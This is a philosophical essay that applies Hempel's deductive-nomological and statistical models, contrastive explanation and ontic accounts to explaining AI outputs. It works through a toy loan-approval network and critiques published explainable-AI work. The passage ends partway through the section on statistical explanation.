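# Models of explanation applied to the outputs of AI systems and the beliefs of AI agents

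## Stating what is to be explained

An explanation answers a question about why something happened or why it is so. Philosophers of science have tried since the late 1940s to say what such an answer must contain, and they still disagree. The dispute now matters in practice because artificial intelligence (AI) systems make or prepare decisions about people, who may want to know why a program turned down their loan application or why a chatbot recommended one treatment over another. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods for answering such questions. Those methods have technical faults, but some problems arise because nobody has first settled which fact needs explaining.

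Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and the statements that explain it the explanans. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have adopted both terms. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI, gives a neural network's classification of an image as an example of an explanandum. The explanans is what the user receives from the explanation method.

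A noun alone does not specify an explanandum, the fact to be explained. In his 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued that a request to explain the aurora borealis has a clear meaning only once someone says which facts about it are in question, such as that it normally appears at fairly high northern latitudes, or that its displays grow brighter and more frequent when sunspots peak. Each that-clause states a different fact, which needs its own explanation. A request to "explain the chatbot" is unclear in the same way, but somebody could meet a request to "explain the fact that the chatbot recommended the cheaper of two flights".

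### From input to output

Stating exactly what an AI system did requires some knowledge of how it computes. A neural network computes in layers. The input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer, and so on until the last layer, which produces one or more scores. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) describes training as an optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs as close as possible to the correct answers in a set of examples. After training, the network uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations each time.

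A network small enough to work by hand shows the whole process. It takes an applicant's income and debt, in some convenient unit, and decides on a loan. Its weights are invented, not trained:

- h1 = max(0, income − debt)
- h2 = max(0, debt − 2)
- score = 2·h1 − 3·h2 + 1
- approve if the score is above 0

An applicant with income 3 and debt 4 has an h1 of 0, because income minus debt is −1, and an h2 of 2, because debt exceeds 2 by 2. The score is 0 − 6 + 1 = −5, so the network refuses the loan. A reference applicant with income 5 and debt 2 has an h1 of 3 and an h2 of 0, so the score is 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 and the network approves the loan.

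Replacing negative sums with zero makes networks hard to follow. In *Axe the X in XAI*, a chapter on whether philosophical accounts of explanation fit machine learning, Páez points out that in a nonlinear system the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others. Two hidden units are enough to show this. Raising the reference applicant's income by 1 increases the score from 7 to 9, but raising the refused applicant's income by 1 leaves the score at −5, because that income still does not exceed the debt.

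A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works on the same principle with far more weights. Its input is the text so far, as a sequence of numbers that stand for words and pieces of words, and its last layer gives a score to every item in its vocabulary. An item with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s / T), where T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. If the vocabulary had only two words, with scores 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and about 81% and 19% at 0.7. The program draws an item at random with these probabilities, so the same input can lead to different outputs. It then adds the item to the text and runs the calculation again. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, use the same loop.

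### What "why did it say that?" can mean

Suppose someone planning a trip asks an AI assistant when to visit a museum, and the reply is: "Go on Tuesday. The museum is closed on Mondays." A companion reads this and asks, "Why did it say that?" The companion might want to know any of these things:

1. Why did the assistant recommend Tuesday and not Wednesday?
2. Why does the assistant tend to recommend weekdays?
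3. Why is the assistant usually right about opening hours?
4. Why does the assistant believe that the museum is closed on Mondays?
5. Why is the museum closed on Mondays?

The explananda are, in order, a single output set against an alternative, a pattern across many outputs, a match between outputs and the world, a belief, and a fact about a museum. (Whether an AI system has beliefs is disputed, and anyone who asks why it believes something assumes that it does.) A true answer to one question can be useless as an answer to another. "The staff have Mondays off" explains why the museum is closed, and would do so even if the assistant had never been built. But it doesn't explain the choice of Tuesday over Wednesday, which may have depended on the random draw.

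### This output and not that one

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that banks are where the money is. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places. Philosophers call the alternative that did not happen the foil. They call a question with a foil, whether stated or not, a contrastive question.

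*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and identifies three things that determine which question someone has asked. The first is the topic, the proposition that the questioner takes to be true and wants a reason for, such as that Adam ate the apple. The second is the contrast class, a set containing the topic and its alternatives, such as that Adam ate the pear or that he refused the apple. The third is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it carries oxygen to the tissues.

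An answer then has the form "the topic, in contrast to the rest of the class, because A". The why-question presupposes that the topic is true, that every alternative in the class is false, and that at least one consideration of the relevant sort is true. The last condition matters for AI because someone who asks for the loan network's motive presupposes that it had one. If it had none, the question has no true answer, however much anyone knows about the network.

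In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that to explain a contrast, an answer must cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Explaining the event and adding that it ruled the foil out is not enough, because fact and foil are often compatible. If Smith contracted paresis, a late result of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not, Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. David Lewis had proposed citing a cause of the event that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. He explained why he went to Monash University in 1979 and not to Oxford by saying that Monash had invited him. But if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, since it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, yet it would no longer explain the choice. On Lipton's account, the Monash invitation explains the choice only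 if Oxford did not invite him.

How we explain the loan network's refusal of the first applicant depends on which applicant serves as the foil. A second applicant has the same income of 3 but a debt of 2, scores 3 and gets the loan. The first applicant's debt of 4 explains why the network refused the first and approved the second. A third applicant has an income of 7 and a debt of 4, scores 1 and also gets the loan. Debt cannot explain this contrast because both applicants owe 4, but they differ in income. The refused applicant differs from the reference applicant in both income and debt. Lipton admits that his model does not yet cover cases with several differences, so that comparison needs further tools.

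Miller's (2017) survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced many AI researchers to the literature on explanation, treats contrast as perhaps the most important lesson of that literature. To explain why a program labelled an image "spider" and not "beetle", it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. The foil, here "beetle", also shows which part of the system the questioner doesn't understand, but people often leave the foil unstated.

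Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, tested how well people and language models infer the contrast, or foil, that a why-question leaves unstated. They gave 200 participants 15 short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose the foil that a questioner probably had in mind. Other groups judged what would happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated best with the chosen foils, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. Four language models then answered the same questions, 50 times each. The most frequent choice of Llama-3.1-70B agreed with that of the human participants in 12 of the 15 stories, and that of GPT-5.2 in 10; two smaller models agreed in 6 and 5. The models' judgements about what could have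 happened instead also did not reliably predict the foils they picked. Newer models have since replaced all four and may well do better. Even so, Besch and Gerstenberg's suggestion to state the foil when asking a chatbot a why-question is worth following, since it takes only a few words.

It is less clear whether every explanation is contrastive. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* holds that even the question why Adam ate the apple can be rephrased as a contrastive one. The obvious foil is that he didn't eat it, but Miller, following Lipton, notes that explaining why something happened rather than not happening amounts to listing all its causes, so this foil doesn't narrow the explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks older theories could account for them if they were.

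Räz has a more practical worry, that a foil sometimes excludes answers it should not. A refused applicant who asks which slightly different figures would have led to an approval takes the network for granted. It may be better to ask why the bank uses this network when another would have approved the loan, or why a program makes the decision at all. This worry seems right and is a reason to choose the foil with care, but it does not help someone who has an unstated foil in mind and gets an answer to a different one.

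### Asking for an explanation and asking for grounds

Hempel drew another distinction that AI makes newly important. People sometimes ask a why-question to get an explanation of something they already accept is the case. They can also ask why in order to get reasons for believing that it is the case, and Hempel called these questions reason-seeking or epistemic. If a forecaster says that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and someone asks "Why should that be so?", the person wants evidence for the forecast, since the hurricane hasn't yet veered and there is no event to explain.

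The two kinds of question are connected. Hempel argued that any adequate explanation of a fact also supplies potential grounds for believing it. But grounds for believing a fact don't always explain it. For example, a refusal letter from a bank is excellent evidence that the bank refused the loan, but it may contain nothing about why.

Explaining an AI system's output requires distinguishing the proposition the system stated from the proposition that the system stated it. Suppose an assistant writes that a museum is closed on Mondays when it is in fact open. There is then no Monday closure to explain, and no good evidence of one. We can still ask why the assistant wrote that the museum is closed, and that question is probably pressing.

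Anyone who confuses the two can mistake a justification for an explanation. A justification, in the sense that Miller adopts, shows why a decision is a good one, and need not describe the process that led to it. The bank might write to the refused applicant, "You owe more than you earn, and people in that position often default." Both statements may be true, and together they are a fair ground for refusal. But an applicant with income 1 and debt 2 also owes more than they earn, and the network approves that loan with a score of 1. The refused applicant's score fell below zero because of the penalty on debt above 2, which the letter does not mention. If a coin toss had produced the refusal, the letter would justify the decision just as well, but nobody would accept it as an explanation.

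*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* sets a looser standard for explanations. When asked why it gave an answer, a language model justifies the answer in terms of the subject matter instead of reporting its activations. The paper holds that people want such reasons, which, if true, make sense of the answer. A model whose training fits the subject can supply them, and they are then correct in the way that any causal explanation is correct, by agreeing with the structure of the subject. This view is largely right for a person deciding whether to believe the answer, but wrong for a person who wants to know why the model gave it. A justification that agrees with the facts about the subject is no evidence of how the model reached its answer, and a fluent justification could accompany an answer produced in a completely different way.

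It is easy to move from one question to the other without noticing. In Miller's invented dialogue illustrating explainable AI, a user first asks why the program labelled an image "spider" and later how it knows that spiders have eight legs. The program replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". This reply explains how the program learned its rule, which is what someone debugging it would want to know, but it is only as good as the labels as evidence about spiders.

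### One output or the whole model

XAI researchers divide their methods by what the methods aim to explain. Local methods aim to explain a specific prediction, and global methods the overall behaviour of a model (*Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). Why a network refused a particular applicant is a local question, while how it treats debt is a global one. Páez observes that most philosophical accounts of explanation were made for single facts or events, so they fit local questions more readily. A trained model covers indefinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs, which makes it more like a law of nature than an event.

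A complete global explanation would also answer the local questions. Räz describes the relation as deductive, because information about all inputs and outputs entails the answer to any question about what some other input would have produced. Someone who has the formulas of the loan network can work out the decision for every possible applicant. Nobody can understand the equivalent formulas for a large network, so researchers often build a surrogate, a simpler model whose outputs roughly match those of the original. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be the original model.

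Inference from local to global is much riskier. Someone who studied only the refused applicant and changed the income from 3 to 4 could conclude that the network ignores income, but the reference applicant's figures show that it does not.

A more general question is why large networks usually do well on examples that were not in their training data, even though many have enough adjustable weights that one would expect them to fit the quirks of that data and fail elsewhere. Räz (2024) found several promising proposals but no satisfactory answer. Explaining a single output could not answer the question, because the fact to be explained is a statistical one about many networks and datasets.

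Räz recommends naming which parts of machine learning serve as the explanans and which part is the explanandum. This clarifies the common claim that people affected by a decision have no interest in the model's inner workings. They may not want the weights explained to them, but they may still want an explanation of the decision that draws on the weights or the training process, because someone who can only enter inputs and read outputs might never find that explanation.

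### Explanations as texts and as facts

The word "explanation" is ambiguous, which has fed a dispute about whether neural networks are explainable at all. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, separates four uses of the word, using the example of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. We can say that a lecturer explains the action potential to a class, that a mathematical model explains it, that the lecturer's mental picture of the process explains it (though this is somewhat awkward), and that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains it. In the last use, the ions explain the pulse because they produce it, whether or not anyone describes the process.

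Craver calls explanation in this last sense ontic, meaning that it consists of things in the world and not of descriptions, and he gives it priority. In his view, a text conveys explanatory information only if it describes what in fact produces or makes up the phenomenon. He imagines a lecturer who teaches that black holes inside the cell cause action potentials. The students understand the lecture and repeat it in the exam, but the explanation is false. A chatbot's answer about its own workings can likewise be clear and confident but false.

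If explanations are facts, every network output has one, since some set of weights and activations produced it. For the refused applicant, the explanation consists of the values 0 and 2 in the hidden units and the arithmetic that led from them to −5. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that neural networks are explainable however complex they are, but it does not rest this claim on the existence of such facts. People who call for explainable AI want someone to state these facts, not merely for them to exist. Páez agrees that the claim is trivial if it only means that the facts exist, but he denies that a true explanatory text is always available. Both sides therefore take the explanans to be a set of statements, and they disagree about whether anyone can supply true ones.

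### Laws, causes, mechanisms and reasons

Philosophers have four main ways of explaining something. One is to derive the explanandum from laws and particular facts, roughly as someone might compute −5 from the network's formulas and the applicant's figures. A statistical version shows only that the explanandum was likely. Another is to cite causes, and so to say what would have had to be different for the applicant to get the loan. A third is to describe the mechanism, meaning the parts of the system and how they work together. In the loan network, one unit responds to income in excess of debt, another responds to debt above 2, and a final sum weighs them against each other. The fourth is to give an agent's reasons, the considerations in light of which the agent judged or acted. A loan officer who turns down an application has such reasons. Nothing in the loan network's arithmetic looks like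 a reason, and philosophers have not agreed on whether systems that write fluent arguments for their own answers have reasons.

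## Deducing an output from laws

Hempel's best-known account treats an explanation as an argument. The conclusion is the explanandum, and the premises, together called the explanans, include at least one law. Someone who follows the argument sees that the event was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws. Hempel called this deductive-nomological (D-N) explanation, from the Greek *nomos*, meaning law. It is the stricter form of his covering-law model, whose other form uses statistical laws.

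### The schema and its conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, introduced the pattern with a thermometer. When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the column drops briefly and then rises fast. The particular facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it went into hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when they get warmer, that mercury expands much more, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The glass therefore warms and widens first, which lowers the mercury, and then the mercury warms and climbs. With C for statements of particular fact, L for laws and E for the explanandum, the schema is:

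- C1, C2, …, Ck
- L1, L2, …, Lr
- therefore E

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the deduction depends on. They must be testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation. Finally, they must be true, a requirement that philosophers now call factivity. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence for the premises, but then an explanation could be correct at one time and become incorrect when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

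Requiring the deduction to depend on a law excludes valid arguments that explain nothing. Hempel discusses soap bubbles that swelled out from under the rims of freshly washed tumblers and then shrank back. "The bubbles first expanded and then receded" implies that they first expanded, but it doesn't explain why they did. Likewise, a log entry showing that a network refused two applicants in a row implies that it refused the first, but doesn't explain why.

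It is harder to say what makes a statement a law. "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" has the same grammar as "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure". But the gas law supports counterfactuals. It implies that if someone had heated the oxygen in this cylinder under constant pressure, the oxygen would have expanded. The statement about the board gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would have been bald if he had been a member. Hempel also required that a law not be equivalent to a finite list of statements about particular things, but he did not require it to have many instances. A statement derived from celestial mechanics about double stars of exactly equal mass could be a law even if nobody had shown that two such pairs exist.

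Hempel admitted that this falls short of a definition, because it relies on counterfactuals, which were poorly understood. He had earlier called the use of such conditionals "a program, rather than a solution", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*.

### Deriving the refusal

The loan network's refusal of the applicant with income 3 and debt 4 fits the schema. The network's formulas serve as the laws, since they hold for any income and debt that someone might enter:

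- L1: h1 equals income minus debt if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- L2: h2 equals debt minus 2 if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- L3: the score equals 2·h1 − 3·h2 + 1.
- L4: the network approves the loan if the score is above 0, and refuses it otherwise.

The particular facts are that the income is 3 (C1) and the debt is 4 (C2). From these, L1 and L2 give h1 = 0 and h2 = 2, L3 gives the score of −5, and L4 gives the refusal. The deduction needs the laws because the two figures alone don't imply a refusal. The laws also support counterfactuals, such as that the network would have approved the loan if the income had been 7.

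Hempel points out that the laws in any D-N explanation imply a narrower law that would be enough for the case at hand, which he calls a minimal covering law. Here, the minimal covering law is that the network refuses anyone with an income of 3 and a debt of 4, which is barely more informative than the refusal itself. L1 to L4 also imply the wider rule that the network refuses everyone who owes 3 or more and earns no more than they owe. For all these people, h1 is 0 and h2 is at least 1, so the score is at most −2. The wider rule yields the refusal in one step and covers many other applicants. It does not yield the exact score of −5, so it would not be enough if the explanandum were the score.

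Explanations often account for only part of what they are meant to explain. Hempel takes an example from Freud, who dated a note in October when it was still September and traced the slip to his wish that a patient due in October had already arrived. Even if such wishes always shape slips of the pen, it follows only that the slip would express the wish somehow, not that Freud would write that particular date. Hempel calls this a partial explanation. "The chatbot declined because its developers trained it to decline questions about explosives" is also partial, since it implies at most that the chatbot would decline, not that it would use the words it did.

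### A classifier of mammograms

Erasmus and colleagues argue that D-N explanation also works for the large networks that hospitals use. Their example is a system from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue, since dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. The system is a ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers. Its developers had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, and used 41,479 of the mammograms for training and 8,977 for testing. In testing, the network agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four categories of density, and 87% of the time when it classified tissue only as dense or not dense. In later clinical use at the hospital, the figures were 90% and 94%.

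These rates are a reason to take the network seriously, but a D-N explanation of a single classification does not use them. A deduction could equally well explain the network's output for an image on which it disagreed with the radiologists. For Erasmus and colleagues, the law-like premises state how the weights and connections turn input values into an output value, and that the network assigns the image to the most probable class. The particular facts include the numbers that encode the image.

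They also mistakenly list the output value among the particular facts. With that value as a premise, the classification follows without the weights, and the argument no longer explains how the image led to the classification. If we delete the premise, we deduce the class from the image and the weights, as we should.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable. They use this claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, to answer the objection that nobody could follow a deduction with millions of premises. To prove it for D-N explanation, suppose that x follows from a law L and some observations. If we replace L with several laws that jointly entail it, x still follows, though the deduction is longer. For example, a steel bearing moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone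 has brought a magnet near. Adding friction, distance and the laws of motion makes this explanation harder to follow but no less valid. On their view, accurate networks may be harder to understand than simple ones but are no harder to explain.

The proof works, but it assumes that there is already an explanation and shows only that a more complicated version is still one. A network's output has a D-N explanation only if true, law-like premises are available. The thesis also has little practical force. Hempel and Oppenheim held that anyone who had the premises of a fully adequate explanation in time could have used them to predict the event. For the mammogram classifier, the only feasible way to carry out the deduction is to run the network again on a computer. A radiologist who asks why it labelled an image "dense" would learn nothing from watching it produce the same label again. Erasmus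 and colleagues accept that people can explain things they do not understand. Their remedy is interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The wider rule about debts of 3 or more is a small example of this.

The thesis may also fail on other accounts of explanation. Prasetya argues in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022) that it is false on the unificationist account, which says that to explain is to give a unified account of many different phenomena. Erasmus and Brunet reply that neural networks are explainable in a way that should satisfy unificationists too.

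### Whether a network supplies laws

Páez denies that a trained network contains anything general. He argues that a description of the network is a conjunction of singular sentences, each about one weight, and Hempel held that no finite conjunction of singular sentences is a law. Páez adds that a network is custom-made for one purpose, and that the features it uses may not correspond to anything outside its data.

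Páez is right that a list of weights is not a law. "The weight from h1 to the score is 2" is a particular fact about one network. But L3, which contains that number, covers every income and debt anyone could enter, and no finite list of decisions is equivalent to it. Páez's own comparison of a trained model to a law of nature also suggests that L3 is like a law.

L3 refers to a particular object, the loan network, but Hempel allowed for this. Galileo's law of falling bodies refers to the Earth, and Kepler's laws, as he first stated them, describe only the Sun's planets, yet scientists use both in explanations. Physicists later explained these laws using Newton's, which mention no individual object. Hempel suggested splitting statements that no known theory covers into a singular fact and a general law. For example, "If anything strikes this window pane sharply, it breaks" becomes the fact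 that the pane is brittle and the law that any brittle object breaks when struck sharply.

The same step works for the loan network. The particular fact is that the bank's computer runs a network with certain connections and weights. The law is that any working computer running such a network produces the outputs its formulas determine. On this reading, the weights belong among the particular facts, and Erasmus and colleagues were wrong to count them as part of the laws, but the deduction is still valid.

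Experiments can test the new law, though it may look like a mere definition of "running the network", because there are several signs that a computer is running a given network. An engineer can read the stored weights, inspect the activations during a run, and check the outputs against a calculation on paper. A computer that passes one of these tests usually passes the others, but a memory fault could make it fail another. Hempel faced the same worry about "brittle". He conceded that the worry has some force when a disposition shows itself in only one way, but most dispositions show themselves in several. A magnetised iron bar, for example, attracts iron filings and also turns a compass needle, and it is an empirical fact that bars which do one do the other.

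Páez is still right that such laws have a narrow scope. They apply only to one network and its copies, and we learn nothing from them about breast tissue or the causes of default. This matters if we want to learn about medicine or lending from the network, but not if we want to know why it gave a certain output.

### Reading the weights and inferring them

Páez also argues that nobody can verify the numbers in a network's hidden layers, so nobody can produce a true explanatory text. He appeals to a concept from statistics. A model is identifiable if a large enough set of training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters, and deep networks typically are not. The loan network shows why. If we swap h1 and h2, along with their weights, every applicant gets the same score as before. The same is true if we double the weights that lead into h1 and halve the weight that leads out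 of it:

- h1 = max(0, 2·income − 2·debt)
- score = 1·h1 − 3·h2 + 1

Someone who saw only applications and scores could never tell these versions apart.

Other weights would have produced the same decisions, but this makes the bank's weights uncertain only to someone who has to infer them from data. The bank can read them, since its computer stores them and uses them in every calculation.

The objection has more force for outsiders. Companies often keep the weights of their most capable language models secret, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download theirs. An applicant who can only enter figures and read decisions cannot know the network's hidden units, but may still arrive at a true law about its behaviour. The rule about debts of 3 or more holds for all three versions of the loan network, and an outsider could support it by trying many combinations of income and debt,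 much as physicists support a gas law by experiment. Hempel and Oppenheim require the premises to be true, and premises can be true even if nobody has verified them. But outsiders often lack a good reason to believe a proposed explanation.

### Fixed computation and random draws

Páez's third objection is that the relation between inputs and outputs is not deterministic. He says that no class of inputs will produce the correct decision every time and that repeating the sampling can change the decision. He adds that a bank that trains a system on features such as income, age and credit history has no guarantee of getting the same predictions from the same inputs.

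This objection conflates several issues. Whether a decision is correct is separate from whether it is deterministic, since a classifier that labels the same dense breast "fatty" every time is wrong but regular. Retraining may well produce a network that decides differently, but the premises of a D-N explanation describe the network that made the decision. Páez himself says, in discussing statistical explanation, that "the trained model does not behave stochastically".

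Hempel, following the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, had already discussed discrete state systems, which at any moment are in one of a finite number of states and move between them according to laws. A deterministic law has the form "state A is always immediately followed by state B", while a probabilistic law gives the transition a probability. Rescher's examples include a decaying radioactive atom and an electronic digital computer. The loan network is also a discrete state system, since a deterministic law covers each step from the input to the decision.

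Chatbots involve chance only in the random draw that picks each next word. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a language model, the network that returns a probability for each possible next word, from a language model system, which includes the software that makes the draw. From the weights and the text so far, we can deduce the probabilities, for example 73% for one word and 27% for another, but not which word the system will pick.

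We can deduce which word the program picked if we add the random draw to the premises. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the first word if the number is below 0.73 and the second word otherwise. If a log shows that it drew 0.81, we can deduce that it picked the second word. So even an unlikely word can have a D-N explanation, although the number 0.81 will rarely satisfy someone who asks why a chatbot gave a strange answer. If nobody recorded the draw, the covering-law model offers only a statistical explanation.

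### Valid deductions that do not explain

The D-N model withstands Páez's objections, at least for people who have access to the weights. Two older problems are harder to answer. Páez deliberately sets them aside, although he remarks that philosophers now consider Hempel's models "museum pieces" because of such objections. Both problems arise even in a network with two hidden units.

The first is asymmetry. Suppose an auditor knows L1 to L3, the applicant's income of 3 and the score of −5, but not the debt. With that income, a debt of 2 or less gives a positive score. A debt between 2 and 3 gives a score of 13 − 5·debt, which lies between −2 and 3. A debt of 3 or more gives 7 − 3·debt, which equals −5 only if the debt is 4. The auditor can therefore deduce that the applicant owes 4. The argument is valid, its premises are true and it needs the laws, so it meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's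 conditions. But the network's score isn't why the applicant owes 4, so the deduction gives the auditor grounds for believing that the debt is 4 without explaining why it is.

Hempel knew of such cases. A law links a pendulum's length to its period, the time it takes to swing back and forth, so we can deduce that a pendulum with a period of two seconds is about 100 centimetres long. Most people would say that the length explains the period rather than the reverse, perhaps because we can change the length at will and the period changes with it. Hempel was not convinced, since we can also change the period at will by changing the length. He saw no clear grounds for deciding which of these deductions are explanations.

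This defence is weaker for a network. An engineer can overwrite the stored score with 10, and the network will then approve the loan even though the debt is still 4. If the engineer instead changes the input debt, the score changes too. The two directions therefore do differ, but the D-N conditions don't distinguish them.

The second problem is irrelevance. Suppose the refused applicant is a woman. It is true that the network refuses every woman who owes 3 or more and earns no more than she owes. This statement is also general and supports counterfactuals, and together with her figures it implies that the network refuses her. But the network receives no information about sex and refuses men with the same figures. The argument meets every condition for a D-N explanation, yet it would lead almost anyone to wrongly suspect discrimination.

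The standard example of this problem is hexed salt. Salt dissolves in water whether or not someone has cast a spell on it, so "all hexed salt dissolves" is true, but the spell does not explain why the salt dissolves. Erasmus and colleagues discuss two versions of the case. They say that if we add a claim about hexed salt to an explanation that already states that all salt dissolves, we make the explanation worse but do not destroy it. If we replace "all salt dissolves" with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", we no longer have a D-N explanation, because the new premise conflicts with what we know. But the case is difficult when "all hexed salt dissolves" is the only law, because that premise is true and the deduction needs it.

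A full derivation of a network's output can include weights that made no difference to it. For the refused applicant, h1 is 0, so the weight of 2 that connects h1 to the score could have been 20 or −20 without changing anything, yet the derivation includes it. For a large network, a deduction that lists every weight may contain a great many like this, and nothing in the deduction shows which ones they are. Erasmus and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. They also mention a common diagnosis, which they link to the philosopher James Woodward, that asymmetry and irrelevance arise because the older models neglect or mishandle causation.

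### Rules added after the prediction

*DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026) uses the D-N schema to structure scientific hypotheses that language models generate, so that each hypothesis must derive a phenomenon from general laws and initial conditions. This is close to Hempel's original purpose, since the explanandum is a fact about the world, but the hypothesis does not explain why the language model proposed it.

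Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino (2025), in *Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs*, applied the schema to the outputs of a credit-scoring system. They used a German dataset that describes 1,000 credit applicants by 20 features each. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees, on 700 of the applicants. They also wrote 15 rules by hand, which they call laws. One rule is that applicants with more than two existing loans are high-risk, and another is that applicants who own property are not. The forest first predicts good or bad credit. A reasoning program then checks whether the prediction follows from the rules and the applicant's data, and if it does, the system turns the rules into a short text. One such text attributes a prediction of bad credit to the applicant's multiple financial obligations and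 to a risky purpose for the loan.

The system was 97% accurate on the remaining 300 applicants. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino report that all 300 predictions were consistent with the rules and that each fell under at least one rule.

The perfect consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the rules can contradict each other. One rule makes anyone with more than two existing loans high-risk, and another makes anyone with a loan of over 12 months not high-risk. An applicant with three loans who wants to borrow for two years is therefore both high-risk and not high-risk. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino acknowledge that their system cannot yet handle conflicting rules. When two rules contradict each other about an applicant, they cannot both be true, and a program that looks for a rule to support a prediction will find one whether the prediction is high-risk or not.

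Accuracy raises a similar problem. At 97% accuracy on 300 applicants, about nine predictions were wrong, yet the rules supported those too. If "high-risk" in the rules means the same as "bad credit" in the data, the rules implied some false conclusions. A valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise, so in those cases the texts failed the condition that the explanans be true.

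Even a consistent set of true rules would not explain the forest's output. The rules imply that an applicant is high-risk, but what needs explaining is why the forest classified the applicant as bad credit. To deduce that classification, we would need a further law that the forest classifies applicants as bad credit whenever the rules imply they are high-risk. The forest learned from 700 examples and did not use the rules.

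In the same paper, one applicant was predicted to have bad credit, and the rule-based text gave the lack of a checking account as the reason. The paper also applies LIME, a widely used XAI method that approximates a model's behaviour around a particular input with a simpler model. In the LIME results, the strongest negative influence was the applicant's status as a foreign worker. LIME only approximates the model, and Páez notes that its results can differ when the sampling is repeated, but it does draw on the model's behaviour. If LIME was right, the applicant received an acceptable banking reason for a decision that depended more on being a foreign worker.

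The texts are therefore justifications, as Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino also call them. A bank could turn them into explanations by letting the rules make the decision. It would first have to remove the contradictions and might lose some accuracy, but the applicant would then read the deduction that produced the decision.

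## Explaining by statistical laws and general patterns

Someone without a chatbot's weights or the log of its random draws cannot deduce what it wrote, but may know how often it produces that kind of output. Hempel held that a statistical pattern like this can explain an event if the event is very likely given the pattern. He called this inductive-statistical (I-S) explanation.

### High probability instead of certainty

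In Hempel's example, John Jones recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. Penicillin doesn't cure every such infection, so no law implies that Jones would recover. But it cures most of them, and that makes his recovery very likely. If p(G, F) is the probability that a case of kind F is also of kind G, the schema is:

- p(G, F) = r
- i is an F
- therefore, with inductive support r, i is a G

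The number r must be close to 1, though Hempel thought any exact minimum would be arbitrary. It measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion that Jones recovered, and is not part of that conclusion. Hempel insisted on keeping the two separate because "Jones will probably recover" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the evidence.

Like the laws in a D-N explanation, a statistical law covers possible cases as well as past ones. "The model gets 90% of such sums right" describes how the model would perform in the long run, including on sums that nobody will ever enter. Hempel's example is a four-sided die, which can have a one-in-four chance of landing on a given face even if someone destroys it before the first throw.

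### The narrowest relevant class

A problem with I-S explanation is that true premises can strongly support two contradictory conclusions, which cannot happen in deduction. Suppose Jones's infection was caused by a penicillin-resistant strain. Patients with that strain rarely recover, so we can construct an argument of the same form, also with true premises, that makes it very likely that he did not recover.

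Hempel's remedy was the requirement of maximal specificity. An explanation is acceptable only if the probability it uses stays the same in any narrower class to which we know the case belongs. In practice, this means using the narrowest class known to make a difference to the probability.

An invented test of a language model on 1,000 sums shows how the requirement works:

| Kind of sum | Number | Correct | Rate |
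|---|---|---|---|
| All sums | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Sums that need many carries | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Other sums | 900 | 870 | about 97% |

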